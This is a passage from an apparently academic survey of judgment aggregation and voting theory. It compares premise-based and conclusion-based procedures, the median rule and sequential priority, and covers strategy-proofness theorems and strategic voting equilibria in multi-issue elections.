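If the questions have correct answers, the group can choose the procedure that is more likely to find them. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, compared the two procedures using Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem states that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. They found that the premise-based procedure is clearly better if the group wants to reach the correct conclusion without any mistake along the way. If only the conclusion has to be correct, the premise-based procedure is still usually better, but the conclusion-based procedure is sometimes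 more reliable.

Suppose three judges each have a 70% chance of being right about the contract and, independently, a 70% chance of being right about the breach. A majority is then right about each question 78.4% of the time. The table gives the chance of a correct verdict on liability.

| Truth | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of the two | 83.1% | 88.6% |
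| Neither | 95.3% | 97.7% |

If the defendant is liable, a judge must get both questions right to vote for liability, which happens only 49% of the time. The premise-based procedure does better because it can combine one judge's correct view of the contract with another's correct view of the breach. If the defendant isn't liable, the conclusion-based procedure benefits because a judge can often reach the right verdict despite a mistake, for example by finding neither a contract nor a breach when there was a contract.

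If the four possible states of the world are equally likely, the procedures are almost tied, at 80.7% for premise-based and 80.9% for conclusion-based. With nine judges, the premise-based procedure does better, at 90.6% to 85.7%. Its advantage keeps growing with the size of the court, because the majority of a very large court is almost certain to be right about each premise, while a direct vote on liability almost always clears a defendant who is really liable.

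The premise-based procedure also reaches the right verdict for the right reasons more often. With three judges, it gets both premises right 61.5% of the time, whichever premises are true. Under the conclusion-based procedure, at least two judges are right about both premises 48.5% of the time.

The kinds of mistakes each procedure makes matter as well as its overall accuracy. Any majority that votes for liability also votes for both premises, so the premise-based procedure finds liability whenever the conclusion-based procedure does, and sometimes when it doesn't. With three judges, it wrongly holds a defendant liable 16.9% of the time when there was a contract but no breach, compared with 11.4% for the conclusion-based procedure. A court that considers wrongful liability much worse than wrongful acquittal might reasonably prefer to vote on the conclusion.

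Dietrich and List point out that, by the jury theorem, contradictions become vanishingly rare as a group grows if independent voters are more likely than not to be right on every issue, because the truth is consistent. This condition applies to the conclusion as well as the premises. When the defendant is liable, judges who are right 70% of the time on each premise are right only 49% of the time on liability, so a court becomes almost certain to contradict itself as it grows. For contradictions to die out, the judges must be right about each premise more than about 71% of the time, since 0.71² is just over one-half.

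Dietrich and List also consider the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic. Voters often share evidence, and misleading evidence can lead most of them to the same wrong answer. Under weaker assumptions, larger groups still do better on questions where voters tend to be competent, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100%. This weakens the claim that a large court is nearly infallible on the premises, but combining different judges' correct answers still helps.

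### Setting an order of priority

The premise-based procedure is a special case of sequential priority, in which the group takes the issues in a fixed order and follows the majority on each one unless its earlier decisions imply the opposite. In the doctrinal paradox, sequential priority always leads to a feasible combination of decisions, but the order determines which one.

| Last issue | Result | Verdict |
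|---|---|---|
| Liability | YYY | Liable |
| Breach | YNN | Not liable, because there was no breach |
| Contract | NYN | Not liable, because there was no contract |

The majority loses only on the last issue. In general, no feasible combination of answers matches the majority on every issue where the procedure does and on another issue as well. But whoever sets the order can choose among the verdicts. List notes that this dependence on order can be an advantage if some decisions deserve priority, as constitutional principles do over ordinary laws.

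Sometimes a group decides issues in the order they come up. List and Pettit describe a party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defense spending, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. If the party rules out more borrowing, its earlier promises require it to cut other spending, whatever its members now want. If most members oppose those cuts, the party can follow them only by breaking an earlier promise.

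Under sequential priority, the group must check at each step whether the next answer is consistent with the earlier ones, which can be hard when there are many complicated issues. Nagai and Ono show that this check is a small, manageable problem in their setting. A later section discusses sequential voting on issues linked by preferences instead of logic.

### The closest feasible combination

Another option is the median rule, which chooses the feasible combination that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest answers in total. It is the best-known distance-based rule, and Nehring and Pivato (2018) study it in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*. Issue-by-issue majority picks the combination, feasible or not, that matches the most individual answers, so the median rule gives the same result whenever that combination is feasible.

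The rule's result therefore depends on the size of each majority. Suppose seven judges cast three YYY, two YNN and two NYN ballots. Contract and breach each win 5–2, and liability loses 3–4. YYY disagrees with the ballots on 8 of 21 answers, while YNN and NYN each disagree on 10 and NNN on 13. The rule picks YYY, overriding the narrow majority against liability. If only one judge votes YYY and three vote for each of the others, contract and breach win 4–3 and liability loses 1–6. YNN and NYN then tie, each disagreeing with the ballots on 8 answers, while YYY disagrees on 12. The defendant isn't liable, but the rule doesn't determine which premise failed.

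The original three judges produce a three-way tie. YYY, YNN and NYN each differ from the ballots on four answers in total, and NNN differs on five, so the court would need another way to choose among the first three.

The median rule does not require separating premises from conclusions or ordering the issues, but it violates independence, since the answer on the contract can depend on how judges voted on liability. The result also depends on which issues are on the ballot. Suppose the three judges also vote on whether the defendant must pay damages, which by law has the same answer as liability. YYY becomes YYYY and disagrees with the ballots on six answers, while YNNN and NYNN disagree on only five. The extra question adds no information about the judges' views, but it breaks the tie in the defendant's favor.

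## Which voting rules give nobody a reason to vote insincerely?

The comparisons so far assume that everyone votes sincerely. But a voter who expects a better result from a different ballot may vote insincerely, and the group then combines ballots that don't all reflect what voters think. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by voting insincerely. When voters may have any preferences, almost no rule is strategy-proof.

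### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings. If voters may have any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favorite among the possible winners. Two yes-or-no issues already give four combinations, so the theorem applies to them.

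The proof is short with two voters, Ann and Bob. Once Ann has voted, the outcomes Bob can still bring about form his menu. Under a strategy-proof rule, Bob always gets the outcome he likes best on the menu, since otherwise he would gain by casting the ballot that produces it. Strategy-proofness also implies that the menu depends only on Ann's favorite, x, and always includes x. So if Ann and Bob have the same favorite, it wins.

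1. Suppose the menu contains x and y but not z. Let Ann rank x first and z above y, and let Bob rank z first and y second. Bob gets y. If Ann instead votes as though z were her favorite, z wins, and she prefers z to y. So under a strategy-proof rule, a menu contains either x alone or every possible winner.
2. Suppose the menu contains only x when x is Ann's favorite, but contains everything when y is. Let Ann rank y first, x second and z third, and let Bob rank z first. Then z wins, but Ann could secure x by voting for it. So all the menus must be of the same kind.
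3. If every menu contains only Ann's favorite, Ann is a dictator. If every menu contains everything, Bob is.

An induction extends the result to any number of voters.

The first step works only if Ann and Bob can have particular rankings. Suppose there are two issues, and each passes if either voter says yes. If Ann votes YN, Bob can bring about YN or YY, so the menu contains two of the four combinations. For Ann to gain from this, there must be a z, either NY or NN, that Ann ranks above YY and Bob ranks first, while Bob prefers YY to YN. If z is NY, Ann can't have separable preferences, because a separable voter whose favorite is YN ranks NY last. If z is NN, Bob can't have separable preferences, because a separable voter whose favorite is NN prefers YN to YY.

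### Why separable voters can be sincere

When voters have separable preferences, every quota rule is strategy-proof, including issue-by-issue majority. If a voter switches from yes to no on an issue, the group's answer either stays the same or changes from yes to no. An insincere vote can therefore change a result only from the answer the voter prefers to the one they don't. With separable preferences, each such change makes the outcome worse for the voter, whatever the results on the other issues, so a sincere ballot is always at least as good.

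The argument depends only on that one voter's preferences, so a voter with separable preferences can safely vote sincerely even when everyone else has nonseparable preferences or votes strategically.

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) describes every rule that is strategy-proof for voters with separable preferences and allows every combination of answers to win. Under these rules, each issue has its own list of winning coalitions, and yes wins if every member of at least one of them votes yes. Quota rules fit this description, with any group of q or more voters as a winning coalition. So does a committee whose chair has a veto and needs one other member's support to pass a proposal.

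With three voters and a single issue, 18 rules give nobody a reason to vote insincerely. Three of them treat the voters alike, requiring one, two or three votes for yes. Of those three, only majority also treats yes and no alike. With n voters and p issues, there are n^p combinations of quotas, all of them strategy-proof for voters with separable preferences.

These rules use only each voter's favorite combination and decide every issue separately. If every combination is to remain possible, a group therefore can't take into account how much separable voters say they care about each issue and still be sure of sincere ballots. By Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem, when there are three or more issues, every one of these rules except dictatorship sometimes picks a Pareto-dominated combination.

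Le Breton and Sen extended the analysis in 1999 to issues with more than two possible answers. They proved that if voters have strict separable preferences, and the set of allowed preferences is rich enough, every strategy-proof rule consists of a separate strategy-proof rule for each issue. Suppose a city must choose between a bus line, a tram and a metro, and must also decide whether to open a park. The city can decide on the park by majority vote. But if voters may rank the three transport options in any order and any of them can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the only strategy-proof rule for transport is to let one fixed voter decide. The theorem doesn't apply to yes-or-no issues because they have only two answers.

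### One nonseparable voter

Separable preferences are necessary as well as sufficient. Take the earlier example of one proposition to lengthen prison sentences and another to build new prisons, in that order, with three voters:

| Rank | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YN | NN | YY |
| 2 | NN | YN | NN |
| 3 | YY | NY | NY |
| 4 | NY | YY | YN |

Only voter C has nonseparable preferences, wanting new prisons if and only if sentences get longer. If everyone votes sincerely, longer sentences pass 2–1 and new prisons fail 1–2, which gives YN, C's last choice. By voting no on longer sentences, C gets NN, which is C's second choice. Voter A, whose favorite was YN, gets a worse result and can do nothing about it.

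Under issue-by-issue majority voting with an odd number of voters, at least three, every voter with nonseparable preferences can gain by voting insincerely when the others cast certain ballots. By definition, some way of settling the other issues makes this voter want to reverse their favorite outcome's answer on one issue. If everyone else settles the other issues that way and splits evenly on the remaining one, the voter gains by voting against their favorite outcome's answer on it. Issue-by-issue majority voting therefore gives nobody a reason to vote insincerely only if every voter's preferences are separable.

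### When some combinations are infeasible

Separable preferences aren't enough to remove the incentive to vote insincerely if some combinations are infeasible. Suppose a town can afford a pool or a tennis court but not both, so voters choose among YN, NY and NN. Issue-by-issue majority always gives a feasible result, because the only infeasible combination, YY, involves just two answers. With three voters whose favorites are YN, NY and NN, both projects fail 1–2. If the voter who favors the pool would rather have the court than nothing, that voter can vote NY instead and get the court built.

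A voter with separable preferences might rank the combinations YY > YN > NY > NN. But such voters can rank the three feasible combinations in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to them.

In *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005) identified the strategy-proof rules for every possible set of feasible combinations. Under these rules, each voter names their best feasible combination, and winning coalitions still decide each issue. But if at least three combinations can win and voters may have any separable preferences, a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship unless each issue either has a fixed answer or can go either way regardless of the others.

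The result is less severe if preferences are additive, meaning that each issue has a fixed value to the voter, who ranks combinations by their total value. The group can then divide the issues into the smallest blocks for which the feasible options in one block never depend on the choice made in another. A block with only two feasible options can use majority voting. A block with three or more needs a dictator, although different blocks can have different dictators. If a club must fill exactly two seats from four candidates, all four candidates form a single block with six feasible options, so only a dictatorship is strategy-proof.

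The dessert example from the first section shows why additive preferences help. Suppose a dessert must contain either syrup or milk but not both, and ice cream is optional. The diner from that example wants every ingredient, but prefers syrup to milk only if there is ice cream. Listing syrup, milk and ice cream in that order, the diner ranks the feasible desserts

YNY > NYY > NYN > YNN.

Two other diners vote YNN and NYN. If the first diner votes sincerely for YNY, syrup beats milk 2–1 and ice cream loses 1–2, so the result is YNN, the diner's least favorite feasible dessert. Voting for milk instead gives NYN. A diner with additive preferences would never need to do this, because the value of syrup compared with milk wouldn't depend on the ice cream.

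### Misreporting a premise

Logical links between issues raise the same problem, but whether a voter gains by voting insincerely depends on what that voter wants from the group's judgments. For example, the three judges vote YYY, YNN and NYN on contract, breach and liability. Under the premise-based procedure, the court finds a contract and a breach, each by 2–1, and holds the defendant liable.

Suppose judge 3, who believes there was a breach but no contract, cares only about the verdict. If judge 3 votes that there was no breach, that premise fails 1–2 and the defendant isn't liable. Judge 2 could get the same verdict by voting that there was no contract. Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither has a reason to vote insincerely, because a vote on liability affects only the verdict.

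Judges who care only about the verdict don't need to know how the others will vote. Voting yes on both premises can never hurt a judge who wants the defendant held liable, and voting no on both can never hurt a judge who doesn't. Dietrich and List, in their 2007 paper on strategy-proof judgment aggregation, prove that the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures reach the same verdict when judges vote this way. Each premise gets exactly as many yes votes as there are judges who want liability, so the vote on each premise is in effect a vote on the verdict.

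Strategic voting undermines two advantages of the premise-based procedure. One is that the procedure gives the court reasons for its decision. If judges 2 and 3 both vote strategically, the court officially finds that there was neither a contract nor a breach, although a majority believes there was a contract and a majority believes there was a breach. The other advantage is accuracy. If the judges in the earlier nine-judge example vote only to get the verdict they believe in, the premise-based procedure's accuracy falls from 90.6% to 85.7%, the same as the conclusion-based procedure's.

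If judges care only about the premises, however, perhaps because the findings will set precedents, the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof, since it is an ordinary majority vote on each premise. Some advocates of deliberative democracy expect people to care about reasons, while economists more often assume that they care about outcomes. Dietrich and List treat which of these people care about as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

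### Dietrich and List's theorem

A voter may be able to change the group's answer without wanting to. Dietrich and List first define the opportunity to do so. A voter can manipulate an issue if the group's answer differs from their own and casting some other ballot would make the group's answer match theirs. A rule is non-manipulable if no voter ever has such an opportunity on any issue.

They prove that a rule that accepts all feasible ballots is non-manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence (defined earlier) and monotonicity, which means that an answer never loses because it gained a supporter. Under such a rule, a ballot affects each issue only through the voter's answer on that issue, and misreporting can only push the result away from what the voter believes.

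To see why independence is necessary, suppose the same voters say yes to an issue in two sets of ballots, but the group's answers on it differ. Suppose also that the voters switch, one at a time, from their ballots in the first set to their ballots in the second. At some point one voter's switch reverses the group's answer, although that voter answers the issue the same way on both ballots. The group's answer therefore matches the voter's with only one of the two ballots. If the voter's sincere ballot is the other one, the voter can manipulate by casting the insincere ballot. Monotonicity is necessary for a similar reason, since without it a voter could sometimes help an answer by opposing it.

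Whether an opportunity to manipulate gives a voter an incentive to do so depends on the voter's preferences. Voters have *closeness-respecting* preferences if they like one outcome at least as much as another whenever it matches their own answers on every issue where the other does, and perhaps on more. A rule is strategy-proof for all voters with such preferences exactly when it is non-manipulable.

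The assumption suits an expert who wants the group to be right and trusts their own judgment, but other voters may not fit it. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming, but doesn't want the group to reach that conclusion because it would lead to higher taxes. Even a dictatorship isn't strategy-proof with voters like this, because the owner, as dictator, would misreport that belief.

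The main theorem applies when issues are so tightly linked that a chain of implications leads from any answer to any other. In that case, a voting rule that accepts all consistent ballots, always gives complete and consistent answers, and allows every answer to win is non-manipulable only if it is a dictatorship. The theorem covers the contract case if the judges also vote on the legal rule that the defendant is liable exactly when there was a contract and a breach. If everyone must accept that legal rule, the group can instead require unanimity for every yes. This gives consistent results and satisfies independence and monotonicity.

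Barberà, Massó and Neme's theorem rules out even the unanimity rule, because the theorem allows voters to want an infeasible combination. A voter might want the court to find a contract and a breach but not hold the defendant liable, and so rank the feasible combinations YNN > NYN > YYY > NNN. If all the other judges vote NYN, this voter gets NNN under the unanimity rule by voting YNN, but gets NYN by voting NYN. A judge whose sincere view is YNN and who wants the court to agree with it wouldn't switch to NYN, because NNN matches that view on two issues and NYN matches it on only one.

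The ways around the consistency theorems also prevent manipulation. The conclusion-based procedure and supermajority rules cannot be manipulated, but they can leave some questions unanswered. When the voters line up from left to right on every issue, ordinary majority voting cannot be manipulated either.

In the 2026 paper discussed earlier, Dietrich and List extend the analysis to numerical questions. Their three experts estimated a country's workforce at 25, 39 and 26 million. The average is 30 million, and expert 1 can bring it down to 25 million by reporting 10 million. The median is 26 million, and expert 1 can't lower it by reporting a smaller number. But medians of linked quantities can contradict one another. The paper proves more generally that if some minimal contradiction involves at least three issues, no non-manipulable rule can accept all consistent ballots, always give consistent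 answers, treat voters alike, and be neutral when the group splits between two combinations. Neutral here means that the same supporters win whichever of the two combinations they back. A rule that requires unanimity for a yes is not neutral in this sense.

### Protection when the majority is consistent

Botan and Endriss propose a weaker standard, majority-strategyproofness, which requires a rule to resist manipulation only when the majority combination is consistent and the group therefore has a clear decision to protect.

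The median rule picks the feasible combination that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest answers. It gives nobody a reason to vote insincerely if the number of voters is odd and each voter prefers outcomes that match more of their own answers. Suppose the majority combination under sincere voting, M, is feasible, so the rule picks it. One voter then misreports, and the rule picks J instead. Let d be the number of issues on which J and M differ.

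1. Before the misreport, M's answer led on each of these d issues by at least one vote, so M's leads added up to at least d.
2. After the misreport, J must match the ballots at least as well as M does, so the leads now add up to zero or less.
3. A voter who switches one answer changes the lead on that issue by two. The voter must therefore have switched away from M's answer on at least d/2 of the issues.
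4. The voter sincerely agreed with M on all the issues where they switched away from it. J therefore matches the voter's sincere answers on no more issues than M does, and the voter hasn't gained.

The proof counts all issues equally, so a voter who cares about one issue much more than the others may still gain by voting insincerely. Suppose three voters rank three options as abc, bac and cba, from best to worst, and treat each pair of options as an issue. The majority ranking is bac. If voter 1 reports acb instead of abc, the majorities form a cycle, and acb, bac and cba tie under the median rule. If the group breaks ties alphabetically, acb wins. The outcome now matches voter 1's preference for a over b but no longer matches their preference for b over c, which benefits voter 1 if the first comparison matters more to them.

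### Rankings of four or more options

Majority-strategyproofness does not cover cases where the majorities contradict one another. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves that rules for combining voters' rankings into a group ranking cannot always prevent insincere voting in such cases. It assumes that each voter prefers group rankings that disagree with their own on fewer pairs of options (the Kemeny distance). With four or more options and enough voters, any rule that follows the majority comparisons whenever they form a consistent ranking will sometimes give a voter a reason to vote insincerely.

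The proof for four options uses nine voters whose majorities contradict one another:

cdba, badc, dbac, cbad, adcb, cadb, dcba, dabc, abcd.

Majorities prefer b to a, a to d and d to b. If voter 1 reports cdab instead of the sincere ranking cdba, a majority prefers a to b. The majority ranking is then adcb, and the rule must choose it. This ranking disagrees with cdba on four pairs. To leave voter 1 no reason to misreport, the rule's choice for the original ballots must disagree with cdba on at most four pairs. Four similar changes, each by a different voter, give four more limits, and only adcb satisfies all five.

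If voter 3 reports dbca instead of dbac, a similar argument with five other changes shows that the rule must choose dcba. Voter 3's sincere ranking, dbac, disagrees with adcb on three pairs but with dcba on only two. So voter 3 gains by misreporting, and the rule isn't strategy-proof.

The proof extends to more than four options by adding the same extra options at the bottom of every ballot. Adding or copying voters extends it to every number of voters above nine except 10, 12, 14 and 16. For four options, a computer proof covers three or more voters. With three options or fewer, the median rule, known for rankings as the Kemeny rule, is strategy-proof if ties are broken suitably.

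Dropping the requirement that a rule follow majorities doesn't help much. Lederer also proves that no strategy-proof ranking rule can both treat all voters alike and always rank one option above another when every voter does, if there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. Such rules do exist for four options with three or five voters.

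Dietrich and List's theorem requires a rule to give no voter with closeness-respecting preferences a reason to vote insincerely, however they weigh the issues. Lederer requires this only for voters who count all pairs equally, so the impossibility for rankings doesn't depend on including voters with unusual priorities.

The gains from misreporting can also be large. Lederer counts the pairs of options that a voter and the group ranking put in the same order. In the worst case under the Kemeny rule with ten options, misreporting multiplies this count by at least 35 compared with voting sincerely. This doesn't indicate how much a typical manipulator would gain.

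### How much must a manipulator know?

A voter usually needs to know something about other people's ballots to gain from an insincere vote. In the prison example, voter C had to know that longer sentences would pass without new prisons. If voter B had favored new prisons without longer sentences, C's no vote on longer sentences would have changed the outcome from YY, C's favorite, to NY.

Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, measures how much a voter must know to avoid this risk. The measure, from Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, assumes that the voter knows some of the other ballots exactly and nothing about the rest. A manipulation is safe if its result is at least as good for the voter as that of the sincere ballot for every possible set of unknown ballots, and better for at least one. A rule's score is the smallest number of known ballots that can make a safe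 manipulation possible.

For a quota rule with n voters and a quota of q, the score is the smaller of q and n − q + 1. If issues have different quotas, the lowest score of any issue applies to the whole rule. With 101 voters and at least two issues, the scores are:

| Yes votes needed | Other ballots a voter must know |
|---|---|
| 51 (majority) | 51 |
| 61 | 41 |
| 68 (two-thirds) | 34 |
| 101 (unanimity) | 1 |

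The formula follows from how many votes a voter must know to be certain of an issue's outcome: q yes votes guarantee that it passes, and n − q + 1 no votes guarantee that it fails. Suppose a city of 101 voters decides by majority whether to have a sports team and a stadium, and one voter would prefer neither but wants the stadium if there is a team. If this voter knows of 51 ballots that support the team, the team is certain, so voting yes on the stadium can only help. That vote changes the result if the other 100 voters split evenly on the stadium.

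A voter who knows 50 of the other 100 ballots can never be sure that an insincere ballot will do at least as well as a sincere one. Whatever those 50 ballots contain, the other 50 could produce a 50–50 split on every issue, leaving the voter to decide them all. A sincere ballot then gives the voter their favorite combination, and any other ballot gives something worse.

When the number of voters is odd, majority voting has the highest score of any quota rule. Yoshimura also proves that no rule in a much wider class does better. Rules in this class use only each voter's favorite, treat voters alike, choose any alternative that everyone favors, and never drop a winner because another voter switches to it.

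A high score doesn't mean that chances to manipulate are rare. One rule keeps the status quo unless everyone votes for the same alternative. When there are more voters than alternatives, it leaves the fewest sets of ballots open to manipulation among rules that treat voters alike, use only their favorites and allow any alternative to win. But its score is 1, because a voter who prefers another alternative to the status quo can safely vote for it after learning of a single ballot for it, which means their own favorite can't win.

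Another way to compare voting rules is by which preferences could ever give a voter a chance to gain from voting insincerely. By that standard, majority voting is among the most manipulable quota rules, tied with every rule whose quotas are all above 1 and below n, the number of voters. With 101 voters, such chances may come up often under majority voting, even though a voter must know at least 51 of the other 100 ballots to be certain of using one without risk.

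The score also treats every possible set of unknown ballots alike, however unlikely. If a reliable poll puts support for the team at 80%, the voter who wants a stadium only with a team still can't be certain that the team will pass, so the poll doesn't count as knowledge. But few people in that position would need to see 51 ballots before voting for the stadium.

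## How do strategic voters behave when all issues are decided at once?

In a small group, voters often have a good idea of how the others will vote. In the earlier vote on a swimming pool and a tennis court, voters 1 and 2 want only the pool, voters 3 and 4 want only the court, and voter 5 wants both. If everyone votes sincerely, both proposals pass 3–2.

Suppose only voter 1 knows the other ballots and votes no on both proposals. The pool fails and the court still passes. Voters 1 and 2 get their second choice instead of their last, voters 3 and 4 get their favorite, and only voter 5 is worse off. But if voter 3 reasons the same way at the same time and also votes no on both, each proposal gets only two yes votes and the town builds nothing, an outcome all five voters like less than either facility alone.

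| | Voter 3 votes sincerely | Voter 3 votes no on both |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 votes sincerely | Both | Pool only |
| Voter 1 votes no on both | Court only | Neither |

Each would prefer that the other give way. If each switches with a probability of one-half, neither can gain by doing anything else, given the values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier. The four results in the table are then equally likely, so the town gets exactly one facility only half the time.

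Switching sides completely doesn't solve the problem. If voter 1 votes for the court alone and voter 3 votes for the pool alone, each proposal again passes 3–2 and the town builds both.

The same thing happens in larger groups that mix sincere and strategic voters. Suppose 400 voters want the pool alone, 400 want the court alone and 200 want both. Each proposal would pass 600–400 if everyone voted sincerely. If up to 99 voters in each camp vote no on both, both proposals still pass. If 101 in one camp do so, the town builds only the other camp's facility, which 800 of the 1,000 voters prefer to building both. If 101 in each camp do so, the town builds nothing.

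### When nobody is pivotal

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots in which no voter could get a better result by changing only their own ballot. In voting, this rules out very little. If three or more voters all cast the same ballot, no single voter can change the result, so nobody can gain by switching. De Sinopoli and Meroni (2017) point out in *A concept of sincerity for combinatorial voting* that any combination of answers can therefore win in some equilibrium.

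One usual remedy is to exclude dominated ballots. A ballot dominates another if it is never worse for the voter and is sometimes better. With a single issue, this leaves only sincere votes. With several issues, De Sinopoli and Meroni show that one ballot dominates another only if the two differ solely on issues where the voter wants the same answer whatever happens elsewhere. A voter whose preference on every issue depends on the others has no dominated ballots, so the remedy does nothing. Suppose three voters all have the ranking

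NN > YY > YN > NY.

If all three vote NY, they get their shared last choice, and this is still an equilibrium with no dominated ballots.

This equilibrium is fragile because a voter can be pivotal only if someone else makes a mistake. If another voter mistakenly adds a yes on the first issue, this voter can turn NY into YY by voting yes on it. If another voter mistakenly drops the yes on the second issue, this voter can turn NY into NN by voting no on it. NY is the wrong ballot in both cases. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975) accounts for such cases by requiring each ballot to remain the best choice when others make rare mistakes.

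Perfection still allows some odd results, because voters may suppose that the most likely mistake is to reverse two answers at once. De Sinopoli and Meroni consider this unreasonable, since people mark each issue separately. They assume that a mistake on two issues is much rarer than a mistake on either one. The equilibria that survive are those in which each voter takes the results on the other issues as settled and votes for the answer they prefer given those results. De Sinopoli and Meroni call such ballots issue sincere.

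Issue-sincere ballots produce a given combination exactly when it is a *local* Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every combination that differs from it on one issue. This is because a voter supports the combination's answer on an issue only if they prefer the combination to the one with only that answer reversed, so the answer wins only if a majority shares that preference.

In the pool-and-court vote, the pool alone and the court alone are both local Condorcet winners. If everyone expects the pool alone, all five vote for the pool and only voter 5 votes for the court. If everyone expects the court alone, all five vote for the court and only voter 5 votes for the pool. The refinement excludes building both and building neither, but voters can't use it to work out which of the two good outcomes to expect.

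In a very small group, even a Condorcet winner can fail the test. Take these three voters:

- Voter 1: NN > YY > YN > NY
- Voter 2: NY > YY > YN > NN
- Voter 3: YN > YY > NY > NN

YY beats every other combination 2–1, and the voters' issue-sincere ballots for it are YY, NY and YN. But voter 1 is pivotal on both issues and can get NN by voting no on both. If the group has three voters of each kind, each issue passes 6–3 and nobody is pivotal. De Sinopoli and Meroni prove that when an electorate consists of at least three copies of a smaller one, every local Condorcet winner is the result of an issue-sincere equilibrium. Every Condorcet winner is also a local one, so in such an electorate it is always a possible result of an issue-sincere equilibrium.

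Voters can also use sophisticated voting, in which they reason about which ballots the others will rule out and then about what remains. Suppose voters 1 and 2 rank the combinations YY > NN > YN > NY, while voter 3 has separable preferences and votes NN. A proposal then passes only if voters 1 and 2 both support it. Neither will vote yes on just one proposal, because that ballot could pass at most one proposal, and both prefer passing none. Of the remaining ballots, YY and NN, voting YY can't hurt, because if the other votes NN, nothing passes anyway. Both therefore vote YY and get their favorite outcome, although both voting NN is also an issue-sincere equilibrium.

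This reasoning fails with three copies of each voter. One of the six who want YY could then be pivotal on the first proposal while the other five pass the second without that voter, so voting yes on only one proposal might be right. De Sinopoli and Meroni show that sophisticated voting never eliminates an issue-sincere equilibrium in replicated electorates.

### What a tie tells a voter

De Sinopoli and Meroni assume that close votes result from unrelated mistakes, so a tie on one issue gives no information about the others. Ahn and Oliveros reach less reassuring conclusions when a tie does give such information. In their model, each voter privately knows how much they value each combination of outcomes. Voters' values are drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows, and the number of voters is odd.

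The exposure problem described earlier, in which a voter wants one answer only if another issue goes a certain way, takes its name from auctions. A bidder who wants two items only as a pair, but must bid for them separately, risks winning one and losing the other, so they have to consider the chance of winning the second item *given* that they won the first. Similarly, a vote on one issue matters only when the other votes on it are tied, so a strategic voter needs to know how likely the second issue is to pass given such a tie, which may be very different from its overall chance of passing.

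Ahn and Oliveros illustrate this with three types of voter. The percentages here are one choice of numbers that fits their example.

| Type | Share of voters | Value of YY | Value of NN | Value of YN | Value of NY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants both | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants neither | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants only the first | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two small groups can do no better than vote sincerely. If the large group also votes sincerely, the first issue gets about 95% of the votes and the second about 90%, so both pass and nine in ten voters are very happy with the outcome.

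But this is not an equilibrium. With 1,001 voters, one member of the large group might reason as follows.

1. My vote on the first issue matters only if the other 1,000 voters split 500–500 on it.
2. Only people who want neither issue vote no on the first, so 500 of the others must be of that type.
3. The remaining 500 voted yes on the first issue. If even one of them wants only the first, at most 499 of the others support the second issue, and it fails whatever I do.
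4. So when my vote on the first issue counts, the second issue is almost certain to fail. I would then be choosing between YN, worth 0, and NN, worth 0.01. I should vote no.

Once the large group votes no on the first issue, it has the same reason to vote no on the second, since passing the second alone is also worth 0. Ahn and Oliveros show that in the only equilibrium without dominated ballots, the large group votes no on both. In a large election both issues fail, although 90% of voters want both to pass. The average value per voter is about 0.06, compared with 0.90 if both had passed.

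The bad outcome is due entirely to the 0.01 that the large group attaches to NN. If that value were zero, voting yes on both issues could never hurt these voters, and both would pass. Slight nonseparability is therefore enough to reverse the result.

Real voters seem unlikely to behave this way. A strategic voter in this model disregards a 90% majority because of what would follow from the 500–500 split in step 1, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10^360 with 1,001 voters. But uncertainty about the exact percentages wouldn't help the large group, since steps 2 and 3 hold whatever the shares are. Sincere voters would avoid this outcome, whereas in the pool-and-court vote sincere voting caused the problem and a little strategic voting helped.

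The example also depends on lopsided minorities. Suppose another 5% of voters want only the second issue, which reduces the large group to 85%. If the large group votes yes on both, half of those who vote no on the first issue now vote yes on the second. In a tie on the first issue, its supporters and opponents would be equal in number, and about 94% of the supporters and 50% of the opponents would back the second issue. The second issue would then get about 72% and pass, so the large group can safely vote yes on both. There is still an equilibrium in which both issues fail, but there is now also one in which both pass.

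Ahn and Oliveros generalize this calculation. In a tie on one issue, half of the other voters support it and half oppose it. In a large election, a second issue is then almost certain to pass if its average support across the two halves is above 50%, and almost certain to fail if it is below. Knowing that the vote is tied complicates the proof because it makes the ballots depend on one another. If one voter said yes, another is slightly more likely to have said no. Ahn and Oliveros handle this by fixing which voters are on each side, which doesn't affect the count on the second issue and makes the remaining uncertainty independent across voters.

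When the other results are almost certain in this sense, a voter has a negligible chance of being pivotal on two issues at once. On each issue, the voter therefore only needs to decide whether they prefer yes or no, given how the other issues would go if this one were tied. Voters who rank the combinations the same way then cast the same ballot, even if their preferences differ in strength.

### Does an equilibrium exist?

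Ahn and Oliveros prove that an equilibrium always exists if every possible set of values has some chance of occurring. Other voters' ballots matter to a given voter only because they determine whether each issue will pass regardless of that voter's ballot, fail regardless, or depend on it. With p issues, there are therefore 3^p possible situations, or nine for two issues. Voters' beliefs about how likely these situations are determine their best ballots, and the ballots in turn determine how likely the situations are. Because small changes in beliefs change only a few voters' ballots, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of beliefs leads to ballots that make those beliefs correct.

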